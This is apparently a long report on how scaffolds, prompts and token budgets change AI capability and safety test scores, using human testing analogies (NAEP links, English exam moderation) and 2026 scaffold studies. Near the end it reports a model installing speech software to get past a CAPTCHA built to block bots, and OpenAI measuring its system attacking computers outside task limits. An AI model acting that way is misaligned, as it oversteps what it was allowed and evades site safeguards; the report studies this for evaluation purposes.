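| Military aptitude test to NAEP mathematics | 8,239 applicants for military service took both tests; projection | Differences of about 0.02 standard deviations, but doubtful motivation on NAEP |

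The North Carolina researchers had every student answer both sets of questions, some starting with the state's and others with NAEP's. The order affected performance, as did motivation or fatigue for some students. So even this design, which gives the most direct evidence about a link, introduced a difference in testing conditions.

The military study had the smallest statistical error in the table, but its result may still have been wrong. The researchers told applicants that nothing depended on the NAEP questions, so some may not have tried hard. In that case, the link would understate what recruits could do, and a larger sample would not have revealed the problem.

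Links also drifted. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. The Council attributes this to lessons coming to match the state's curriculum and test, which in effect makes the state test easier for each new group of pupils while NAEP stays about as hard as before. To use made-up figures, suppose a score of 150 on a state test corresponded to 250 on NAEP when the state introduced rewards for schools. If teaching to the test later raises similar pupils to 155, the old conversion table will show a gain on NAEP that they would not have made. Even if the extra points reflected real learning of material that NAEP doesn't cover, the table would be out of date.

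An AI developer could cause the same drift by refining its scaffold on its own exercises year after year. A link estimated before those refinements would overstate how well the developer's later models would do on another developer's test.

When a link fails, the cause is seldom clear from the results. In another study of four states, the link to NAEP varied between states by 0.18 to 0.6 standard deviations. The researcher could not tell whether the cause was the tests, their content, the students' motivation or the kind of students in each state. Links have been more accurate when used only to predict group results. A link between NAEP and an international survey predicted the shares of Minnesota eighth-graders in the international top tenth and top half to within 2 to 5 percent.

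### How English examiners moderated marks

England's examining system had larger differences in conditions and relied on moderation. *Comparability Across Assessments* (Burton and Linn, 1994) reports that nine boards set secondary-school examinations and each school chose the board that suited it. The boards had different syllabuses, types of paper and marking schemes. Teachers also marked some of their own pupils' work, so the system needed ways to compare teachers as well as boards.

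In moderation by inspection, an outside examiner, the moderator, re-marks a sample of work that the teacher has already marked. The sample has to be chosen by the moderator or at random, because a teacher who chose it could mark those pieces severely and so gain higher grades for the whole class. One procedure checked whether the two sets of marks had a similar spread, whether one marker was consistently more generous, and whether both put the pupils in a similar order. If any difference exceeded a set limit, a second moderator decided whether to adjust the teacher's marks. The limits were partly arbitrary, and their users justified them by saying they had worked in practice.

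Early schemes raised or lowered all of a teacher's marks when the moderator found them too harsh or too generous. This works only if the teacher and moderator rank the pupils in the same order, because a uniform adjustment cannot change the ranking.

In statistical moderation, the teacher decides the order of the pupils, and an external paper sets the level and spread of the school's marks. Suppose a teacher's marks have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, while the same pupils average 60 on the external paper with a standard deviation of 8. A pupil whom the teacher gave 80 is one standard deviation above the teacher's mean, so the pupil's final mark is 60 + 8 = 68. A second method gives the teacher's top pupil the highest external mark in the class, the next pupil the second-highest, and so on. A pupil's final mark may therefore be one that a classmate earned on the external paper.

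Both methods assume that the external paper tests much the same abilities as the teacher assesses. Specialists suggested that correlations below .50 or .60 were probably too low, a much looser standard than the .866 Dorans proposed for concordances. The methods also need fairly large groups, since one unusual mark can distort the result for a small class.

Some schemes adjusted a class's marks only when they differed from the external average by more than a set limit. Moving the marks just inside the limit let a generous teacher's pupils keep part of their advantage. Moving them all the way to the average penalised a class just outside the limit, while a class just inside it lost nothing. In 1976, England stopped using common tests to compare exam boards because of doubts about whether the tests were relevant and fair.

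Exam boards also had their examiners judge scripts from other boards. In a 1983 study of three boards, examiners found reasonably consistent differences between the boards' standards in physics and mathematics, but the results for French were too inconsistent to support a conclusion. Judgements of language work were probably more subjective, and the examiners lacked some of the evidence, such as the oral examinations. Examiners from the same board differed from one another about as much as examiners from different boards did.

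The most useful figures on error come from vocational colleges, which used statistics to flag classes with suspicious grades and then had people investigate them. In a 1985 study, a broad test flagged 19 of 182 classes. College staff and moderators reviewed these and confirmed that the grading was out of line in 6, rejected the finding in 9 and could not decide in 4. A subject-specific test flagged 9 of 69 classes, of which they confirmed 5 and rejected 3. A later version of the system flagged 8.3 percent of classes in 1991. Investigators attributed 59 percent of these cases (about 5 percent of all classes) to grading standards, and most of the rest to unusually good or poor courses. Adjusting grades from the statistics alone would have lowered the grades in some of the unusually good courses.

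Burton and Linn conclude that neither an external test nor human judgement is satisfactory alone, and suggest using the test to find discrepancies and judgement to resolve them. But judgement against shared descriptions has errors too. In an Iowa study that the National Research Council summarises, experts used NAEP's descriptions of achievement levels to set pass marks on a commercial test, and these were more lenient than NAEP's. Among students who took both tests, two-thirds or more of those at the advanced level on one test were at a different level on the other.

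### How far the comparison with AI models holds

NAEP altered its own procedures, documented the changes and kept most conditions the same for everyone. AI developers each choose their own tools, scaffolds and budgets, so conditions can differ far more between two hazard tests than NAEP's did between 1984 and 1986. The human results show that modest changes can mislead a careful testing organisation, but the sizes of the effects don't carry over to AI models. For example, a model doesn't get tired or lose interest because a test has no stakes, but it may be given a command line in one test and not in another.

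The English boards are a closer match in one respect, because they and their teachers also made many of their own choices, and the teachers had an interest in the outcome. However, moderators could read the pupils' work and change grades, whereas a regulator that sees only a developer's summary can't examine the underlying work or change the results.

Researchers can run much more informative experiments on AI systems than on people. NAEP's 2004 bridge study needed about 38,000 students for reading alone, and it could estimate only how the change in procedures affected groups, not individual students. Testing the same students under both procedures would have given only a rough estimate of the individual effects, because a student can repeat a test only a few times.

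With an AI model, a tester can run the same tasks hundreds of times in each of two scaffolds. Suppose a model's true success rate on a task is 20 percent in one scaffold and 35 percent in the other. With 100 independent runs in each, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, and with 1,000 runs in each it is about 2. The tester can therefore measure how that model responds to the change of scaffold, including how its response differs from the average.

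More runs don't add models to the sample, though, so a precise result for five models may be a poor guide to a sixth. The estimate also depends on the tasks and conditions used, just as the NAEP result depended on its questions.

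## Experiments that change the scaffold or prompt and keep the model fixed

An analyst can correct for a scaffold with a single number only if the scaffold affects every model about equally. The direct test is a crossed experiment, in which several models attempt the same tasks in each of several scaffolds. Researchers published many such experiments in 2026, mostly on programming, web research and office work. In some, scores differed by only a few points between scaffolds, while in others a single model's score differed by nearly 30 points.

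### Large effects that differ between models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, with predictions published before any data were collected. GAIA tests AI assistants on questions that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model had three attempts at 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out.

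The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold at Level 2, in percentage points.

| Model | Counting runs hit by a software fault as failures | Leaving those runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The columns differ because Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the testing software could not read, mostly when Claude models ran in the two planning scaffolds. Without the affected runs, Opus was right 84 percent of the time with the planner, actor and rater and 56 percent in ReAct. The true gap is smaller than these 28 points if the errors mainly hit harder questions, and larger than the 14 points measured with the affected runs included if any of those runs would have succeeded.

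A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the scaffolds affect all five models equally, whichever runs Starace included. With the faulty runs removed, Opus gained 1.2 to 1.3 logits from the planning scaffolds compared with ReAct, and most of the other models gained less. The two models in the earlier worked example were only half a logit apart on the same scale.

Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. At Level 1, with the faulty runs removed, this held for the Claude models. The gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the most capable of them. Opus already answered 83 percent of the Level 1 questions correctly in ReAct, so a better scaffold had less room to improve its score. The prediction failed at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all.

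ReAct came with a full web browser, whereas the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of planning with the effect of the tools. Opus did about equally well in both planning scaffolds, so nearly all of its gap is between those scaffolds and ReAct, and may partly reflect the tools. Comparing the two planning scaffolds gives some cleaner evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. At Level 1, Haiku scored 23 percent in the plan-first scaffold, clearly below its score with the planner, actor and rater, while GPT-5.5 scored 84 to 85 percent in both.

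The other confound is that Starace left the models' built-in reasoning mode off to save money. A model that already plans at length before acting might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested newer models and found that the scaffold can decide which of two leading models looks better. They ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and added some runs in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own scaffolds. One benchmark consisted of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the following numbers of them:

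| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +5 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −11 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −19 |

Claude solved 17 fewer tasks with PI than with OpenHands, while GPT-6 Astra solved 7 more, so the gap between the two models shifted by 24 tasks, or 38 percentage points. No single correction for PI could suit both models, because it would have to raise Claude's score and lower GPT-6 Astra's. Only one run per task counted, but chance would give this shift a standard error of at most about 8 tasks. The shift is the largest between any two of the five models on this benchmark, so a repeat would probably find a somewhat smaller one.

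Li and colleagues kept each scaffold's own rules for managing context, retrying and stopping. They requested "high" reasoning effort in every scaffold, though that label may not mean the same budget in each. One therefore can't tell from their results which component caused a difference. This matters less for linking, because two developers' scaffolds would also differ in many ways at once.

The run records suggest why the models responded so differently. PI's command line has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can block the run until the whole task times out. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on more than half of its commands and does well in PI. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, often sent edit commands without the required text. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures, which stopped 48 Kimi runs. In openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing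 files, Kimi avoided the mistake and got its best score on all three benchmarks. A scaffold's rule about one kind of mistake doesn't affect a model that doesn't make that mistake, so there is little reason to expect a scaffold to have the same effect on every model.

In one image-editing task, Kimi ran into the same hanging command in two scaffolds, openJiuwen and PI. openJiuwen returned a timeout message after 300 seconds, and Kimi found the cause and finished the task. PI returned nothing, and the run failed at the 40-minute deadline. The failure in PI is weak evidence of whether Kimi can recover from such an error, because PI gave it no sign that one had occurred.

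A developer's own scaffold wasn't always the best one for its model. Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, gave Claude its highest score on two of the three benchmarks, but OpenAI's Codex didn't give GPT-6 Astra its highest score on any of them. A regulator therefore can't assume that a model will score highest with its developer's scaffold.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking of three models changed with the scaffold on τ-bench, which tests whether an AI agent can help a simulated user while following a set of policies. The researchers tested each model in the benchmark's four scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's average score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. But the researchers ran each model and scaffold combination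 only once on 15 tasks, so 0.267 amounts to four tasks. The differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers say chance could produce a spread of about that size.

A much clearer case in the same paper comes from ComtradeBench, where a model has to collect records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold automatically retries failed requests, removes duplicates and submits the answer, and on one task seven models submitted exactly the same data. When the researchers left all of those steps to the models, four still got perfect scores, GPT-4o fell from 1.0 to 0.4, and the other two fell to 0. This was a single task with five runs per model, but it shows that a scaffold can handle so much of a task that the test no longer measures the model.

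### Small average effects

In several other studies, by contrast, the choice of scaffold made little difference to average scores. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. The scaffolds also produced the same characteristic failures with both models, which is some evidence that a scaffold's effect is constant across models. However, token use per solved task differed by up to 40 times, so the pass rates might have diverged under a tight token limit.

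An experiment of this size can easily miss a moderate effect. If two scaffolds give different outcomes on a fifth of 50 tasks, the difference in pass rates has a standard error of about 6 points, so a true gap of 10 points could show up as 4. Two models are also too few to show how much an interaction varies.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) provides firmer evidence of small effects. On the larger of its task sets, it compares three pairs of scaffolds for each of four models. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the 90 percent interval excludes any difference of more than 5 points. But for two of the three pairs, a test rejected the hypothesis that the difference was the same for all four models. The effect of changing scaffolds did vary by model, but mostly by modest amounts, and a correction based on the average effect would usually have been wrong by only a few points.

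In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested three models, each with two scaffolds, in more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. The experiment, called Corral, covered eight fields, from molecular simulation to chemical analysis. The models' reasoning ability, estimated from separate questions, accounted for 41.4 percent of the variation that the researchers' statistical model explained, while the scaffold accounted for 1.5 percent. In nearly all the fields, scores differed more between models than between scaffolds.

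However, the two scaffolds, ReAct and a structured way of calling tools, were fairly similar, and both used standardized tools. The three models differed greatly in ability, ranging from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average effect can also be small when a change of scaffold helps some models and hurts others.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks of safety, not capability, both without a scaffold and in three different ones. The study had 62,808 observations, and scaffolds explained 0.5 percent of the variation in outcomes. For two of the scaffolds, the average effect was within 2 percentage points, a margin Gringras had set in advance as negligible.

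The third scaffold, called map-reduce, divides a question among several calls to the model and combines the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. The average change across all six models was only about 2 points, so using that average to correct for the scaffold would have left large errors in both models' scores.

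Part of the apparent scaffold effect came from a change in answer format. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras explains that the map-reduce scaffold usually passed on multiple-choice questions without their answer options. A version that kept the options recovered 40 to 89 percent of the lost points. Format also had large effects without a scaffold. On a social bias benchmark, the average score was 83 percent with multiple-choice answers and 99.2 percent with open-ended ones, and the spread between models shrank from 8.4 points to less than 2.5. The two formats needed different scoring methods, which may account for some of the difference in average scores.

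Gringras used Opus 4.6, one of the six models, to build the testing software, but the conclusions held when Gringras excluded that model from the analysis. A more basic limitation here is that the tests measured behaviour such as bias and sycophancy. A scaffold could leave such behaviour unchanged and still greatly improve a model's ability to complete a long task.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) describes a milder version of the same cancellation. In each of five scaffolds, four models handled 156 cases about the conduct rules for banks. The scaffolds' average scores across the models ranged only from 87.3 to 92.1 percent. But one Qwen model was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy. The test for interaction between model and scaffold gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

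### Changes of prompt

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, tested smaller changes by running the model gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is) on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. The test has only 198 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant differences. These checks used one model, so they don't show whether another would respond differently.

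Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, changed GPT-5's result by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent. The setup plausibly matters more in programming tasks, where the scaffold affects each of perhaps a hundred steps, than in multiple-choice questions, where the model has one thing to do and most prompts convey it well enough.

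Prompts can matter more when they change how the model approaches a task. Gringras had models review their answers to the bias benchmark, first with neutral instructions and then with instructions to look for bias. The neutral instructions had almost no effect on any model, but the instructions to look for bias lowered Opus's safety score by 2.3 points and a Mistral model's by 22, because the models overturned correct answers. Two developers whose scaffolds differed only in the review prompt could therefore get different rankings from the same test.

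### Why the results clash

Some of the disagreement comes from reporting scaffold effects as a share of variance. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, explain the calculation and apply it to five models, five scaffolds and 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each combination. They write the average score of model m in scaffold h on run σ as

y = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhσ

where μ is the overall average, α_m is the model's effect, β_h is the scaffold's average effect, γ_mh is the interaction and ε_mhσ is the variation between repeated runs. Unlike the earlier logit model, this one works directly in points. Squaring each component and adding up over all the runs gives its share of the total variation.

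Li and colleagues' published scores allow the same calculation for their five models and four scaffolds. Because they counted one run per task, their interaction also includes chance. The shares below are percentages:

| Tasks | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tasks (average of four types) | 58 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 88 | 2 | 10 | Included in the interaction |
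| TUA-Bench (general computer use) | 33 | 30 | 37 | Included in the interaction |
| ALE-CLI (professional work) | 33 | 36 | 31 | Included in the interaction |

The last three rows come from the same models and scaffolds, yet the scaffold's share ranges from 2 to 36 percent, mainly because the spread between the models differs. Their average scores ranged from 7 to 54 percent on Terminal-Bench 4, but only from 57 to 64 percent on TUA-Bench. When models are far apart, the differences between them make up most of the total, and every other share looks small. Claude and GPT-6 Astra swapped order in the same Terminal-Bench 4 scores that give the scaffold a share of only 2 percent.

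Wang and colleagues' results also depend on which models are included. When they tested finding facts in long patient records, scores varied less between scaffolds than between models across all five models, but the reverse was true for the three models in their main table. Corral's 1.5 percent comes from three very unequal models and two similar scaffolds, so it can't be applied to a comparison of two leading models in two developers' scaffolds.

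The correlation between models' scores in two scaffolds is a better guide for linking. On Terminal-Bench 4, the five models' scores in OpenHands and PI have a correlation of 0.80, below Dorans's minimum of 0.866 for a concordance. The correlations for the other five pairs of scaffolds range from 0.87 to 0.95. Much of the correlation comes from the two weakest models, which did badly in every scaffold. Among the three strongest, the correlation between OpenHands and PI is about zero. These figures are very rough because there are so few models, but they suggest that a link between scaffolds could separate weak models from strong ones and still fail to rank the strong ones.

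#### Scaffolds and tools

Studies also differ in how much of the scaffold they change. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold in which they could switch off one component at a time. Removing the planning tool lowered the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by 0.18 on browser tasks, leaving it near zero. The same change made no difference to the score of a Qwen model. The effect of even one component can depend on the model, so two scaffolds that differ in a dozen ways have many more chances to affect models differently.

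The way models call tools can affect their results for trivial reasons. In another version of that scaffold, models had to search for a tool and then run it through a special command. They often found the right tool but called it directly by name instead of using the command, so the scaffold rejected the call. The Qwen model made this mistake in 95 of 96 attempts at a set of medical calculations. It used three times as many tokens and got the same score, whereas GPT-OSS-120B lost points on all four types of task.

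#### Types of task

Scaffolds often affect whether a model delivers an answer more than whether the answer is right. Wang and colleagues compared scores on questions that every scaffold had answered, for two of their four types of task. In eight of ten cases the scores differed by 0.02 to 0.06, while the share of runs that ended with an answer differed by up to 0.54. A model has more chances to run out of time or stop early on a long task, so scaffold effects should tend to be larger on long tasks than on short questions.

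*When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the scaffold could reverse the ranking of models. But the effect of unfinished runs depends on the model. One DeepSeek model properly completed 91 to 94 percent of its runs on average in each of four scaffolds, so correcting for unfinished runs would have changed little for that model.

A scaffold may also help on some tasks and not others. Ríos-García and colleagues tested an extreme form of help by inserting steps from an earlier successful run into a model's context. On tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as building a program to predict chemical properties, one or two steps were enough to beat the usual score. On tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from measurements, models improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

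#### Sample size

Small samples can both hide scaffold effects and create false ones. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a DeepSeek model's scores in three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another on the first run, but the second run by itself would have looked like a scaffold effect. Wang and colleagues identified the leading scaffold for each of 20 combinations of model and task type, but its lead over the runner-up was clearly above zero in only two.

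Chance could also explain some or all of the interaction that Li and colleagues measured. On Terminal-Bench 4, variation between runs would be expected to produce at most about half of it, even if every task were as unpredictable as possible. On their other two benchmarks, chance could in principle produce all of it. Their evidence for interaction is therefore strong on Terminal-Bench 4 and weak on the other two. Repeated runs of the same tasks would settle how much of the interaction is due to chance.

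### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

If scaffolds affected stronger models less, the linking problem would shrink as models improved. *Harness-Bench* (Li and colleagues, 2026), which pairs every model with every scaffold, found that weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Epoch AI has the same impression of programming tasks. Starace found this pattern at Level 1 but not at Level 2.

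Li and colleagues' scores also show no consistent link between how strong a model is and how much the scaffold changes its score. On TUA-Bench, the gap between a model's scores with the best and worst of the four scaffolds was 5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 7 for Claude, against 9 to 14 for the three weaker models. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude had the largest gap, at 27 points, and the weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had the smallest, at 6.

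Task difficulty could explain both patterns. A strong model has little to gain on easy tasks, and a weak one fails hard tasks with any scaffold. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed between 2 and 6 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, so its score had little room to vary. If this explanation is right, scaffold effects will be largest for the models a test is well suited to measure. Developers will probably keep writing harder hazard tests as models improve, so newer models may remain just as sensitive to the scaffold.

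### Hazard-related tasks

Most of the evidence comes from harmless tasks. Of the benchmarks above, Terminal-Bench 4 is probably the closest to a simulated break-in, because the model works at a command line for up to eight hours and has to recover from its own errors. That similarity makes a substantial interaction plausible in tests of hacking, but it doesn't show how large the interaction would be.

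Two recent benchmarks on software vulnerabilities vary the scaffold. *SWE-Test* (2026) has seven models look for weaknesses in software, using scaffolds that include some built by the models' developers. Most of its controlled comparisons keep the scaffold fixed, and it runs each combination of model and scaffold only once per task, so any interaction between the two would be hard to separate from chance. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has models both find and repair vulnerabilities, and gives every combination the same limits of 90 minutes and $10 per task. Its first round has 615 tasks, compared with 63 in Terminal-Bench 4, so such a design could detect much smaller interactions if several models run in each scaffold.

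Scaffolds may have even larger effects on what a model is willing to do. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its system attacked computers outside the limits of its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with the scaffold and system prompt of a real product. If both rates are low, that is a change of at least 4.6 logits, several times the effect that Starace found for Opus. OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so their effects can't be separated, and other developers' systems may respond differently.

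Li and colleagues describe a case in which a small difference between scaffolds changed a model's score. GPT-6 Astra attempted the same shopping task in three scaffolds and encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs, in each. Each time, it stopped and asked the user to solve the puzzle. Two of the scaffolds ended the run there, and the model scored 0. The third automatically prompted it to continue, and it then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the puzzle and received full marks. A hazard test that counted getting past a CAPTCHA as a dangerous capability would have recorded a success in one scaffold and a failure in the other two.

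## Experiments on inference budget, context management and computing resources

A test run can end because the system has finished or because it has used up its budget. A run that fails because it used up its budget might have succeeded with more tokens, so a score is the success rate at one particular budget. Most published scores are single points on a curve of success rate against budget.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, construct the curve from the records of individual runs. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens that run i had used when it first succeeded. On a pass-or-fail test with N runs, the success rate at budget t is

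S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / N

A run that never succeeds counts as a failure at every budget. The curve never falls as t grows.

The following figures are invented:

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 34% | 20% |
| 10 million | 42% | 40% |
| 100 million | 50% | 60% |

Model A gains 8 points from each tenfold increase in token budget, and model B gains 20. At equal budgets, A scores higher than B only below about 15 million tokens. If A's developer tests with 100 million tokens and B's with 1 million, A leads by 50 percent to 20. If the developers swap budgets, B leads by 60 percent to 34.

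If a larger budget raised both models' scores by the same number of points, one correction would work for both. When the gains differ, model and budget interact, so the gap between the scores depends on the budget even if the same model scores higher at every budget.

Differences in budget are easier to correct for than differences in scaffold, because a long run contains a shorter one. A developer that runs its model to 100 million tokens and records the token count at each success can also report the score at 10 million or 1 million. These smaller-budget scores are only approximate if the model can see its remaining budget, since it might work differently under a tighter limit. Nobody can work out from runs in one scaffold how the model would have done in another.

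### How much more tokens help

McFadyen and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, all in one ReAct scaffold. Each model had ten runs per task, and in half of them the scaffold told it whether each submitted answer was correct. The table shows the average gain from extending the usual budget, in points:

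| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

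McFadyen and colleagues give margins of 11.0 and 10.4 points for these averages on the first two benchmarks, nearly as large as the gains. Some models therefore gained much more than others, so adding 12 points to every low-budget score would be a poor correction. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems.

The gains on the programming benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so developers could use very different budgets above that level and still get comparable scores.

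#### Cyber tasks

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 narrow cyber tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. To judge whether a curve had levelled off, they measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(limit) − S(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

This is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treated anything below 1 as levelling off. All ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens. The threshold is sensitive, because five attempts at each task give a model 355 runs, and two extra successes in the last doubling of tokens are enough to exceed it. The results from all ten models together are therefore better evidence of continued gains than the result from any one model.

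On a longer cyber exercise scored in 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model had levelled off at a low score and the newest at a high one. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model has reached its limit or that it has little of the test left to complete.

AISI found that about 8 percent of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only in attempts with at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. The latest models scored even higher with 100 million or more. In earlier work, AISI had found that the success rate rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes 4.3 doublings, so a model that gained 3 points per doubling (a made-up figure) would score about 13 points higher. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because success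 rates can't exceed 100 percent.

AISI also reports results as 80 percent time horizons. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI published an earlier set of horizons, so the 14-hour figure may be partly an extrapolation.

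Newer models gain more from a larger budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had previously estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If that rate applies here, they would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one. Over a year, horizons would grow about 6-fold at 2.5 million tokens and 17-fold at 50 million. The larger budget would therefore multiply a new model's horizon by a factor nearly three times as large as for a year-old model. An analyst who applied the older model's correction to the newer one would underestimate the newer model's horizon at 50 million tokens by that same factor of nearly three.

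Part of the explanation may be that longer tasks need more tokens. Across AISI's cyber tasks and software tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, the minimum number of tokens any system needed to finish a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models are more likely than older ones to be able to finish those tasks. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed the 32-step exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

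#### Attempts and feedback

Two tests with the same token budget can differ in how the model may use it. Ten million tokens could go to one long attempt or ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over several attempts helped most on plain questions and least on tasks, such as simulated break-ins, where the model works in a persistent computer environment.

Feedback during a run also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers raised its score by 25.2 points when the scaffold indicated whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when it didn't. The researchers counted a run as successful if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. In its cyber runs, AISI also told models when they had succeeded, so its curves aren't directly comparable with those from a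 developer that gives no such signal.

### Two problems or five

When tasks are at the edge of what models can do, the number they solve can depend heavily on the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time.

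Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models scored zero, so the test can't rank them at this budget.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Counting every attempt, the model solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. It had solved the original two in all ten attempts at them. The other three were less reliable:

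| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

None of these successes would have fitted within a $300 budget. But the model also had more attempts and sometimes a different set-up, so the rise from two to five doesn't measure the effect of a larger budget alone. Comparing the five with the other models' zeros is also unfair, because those come from single attempts at $300. Epoch AI still reports GPT-6 Astra's score as 3 percent, from the official run.

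According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved a total of 17 of the problems by late October 2026, many through a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI lists outside solutions separately from its own runs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom object that companies announcing AI solutions to open problems often leave out the failures, the number of attempts and the cost. Without that information, a count of solved problems can't be plotted against attempts or cost.

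### Context management on ARC-AGI-3

How a scaffold handles the record of a long run can matter more than how much the model reasons. ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually good test of this because each task is an unfamiliar game whose rules and goal the model has to work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two scaffolds, or harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model should reason:

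| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Provider Adapter score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Provider Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 36 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 60 | 48 | 19 |
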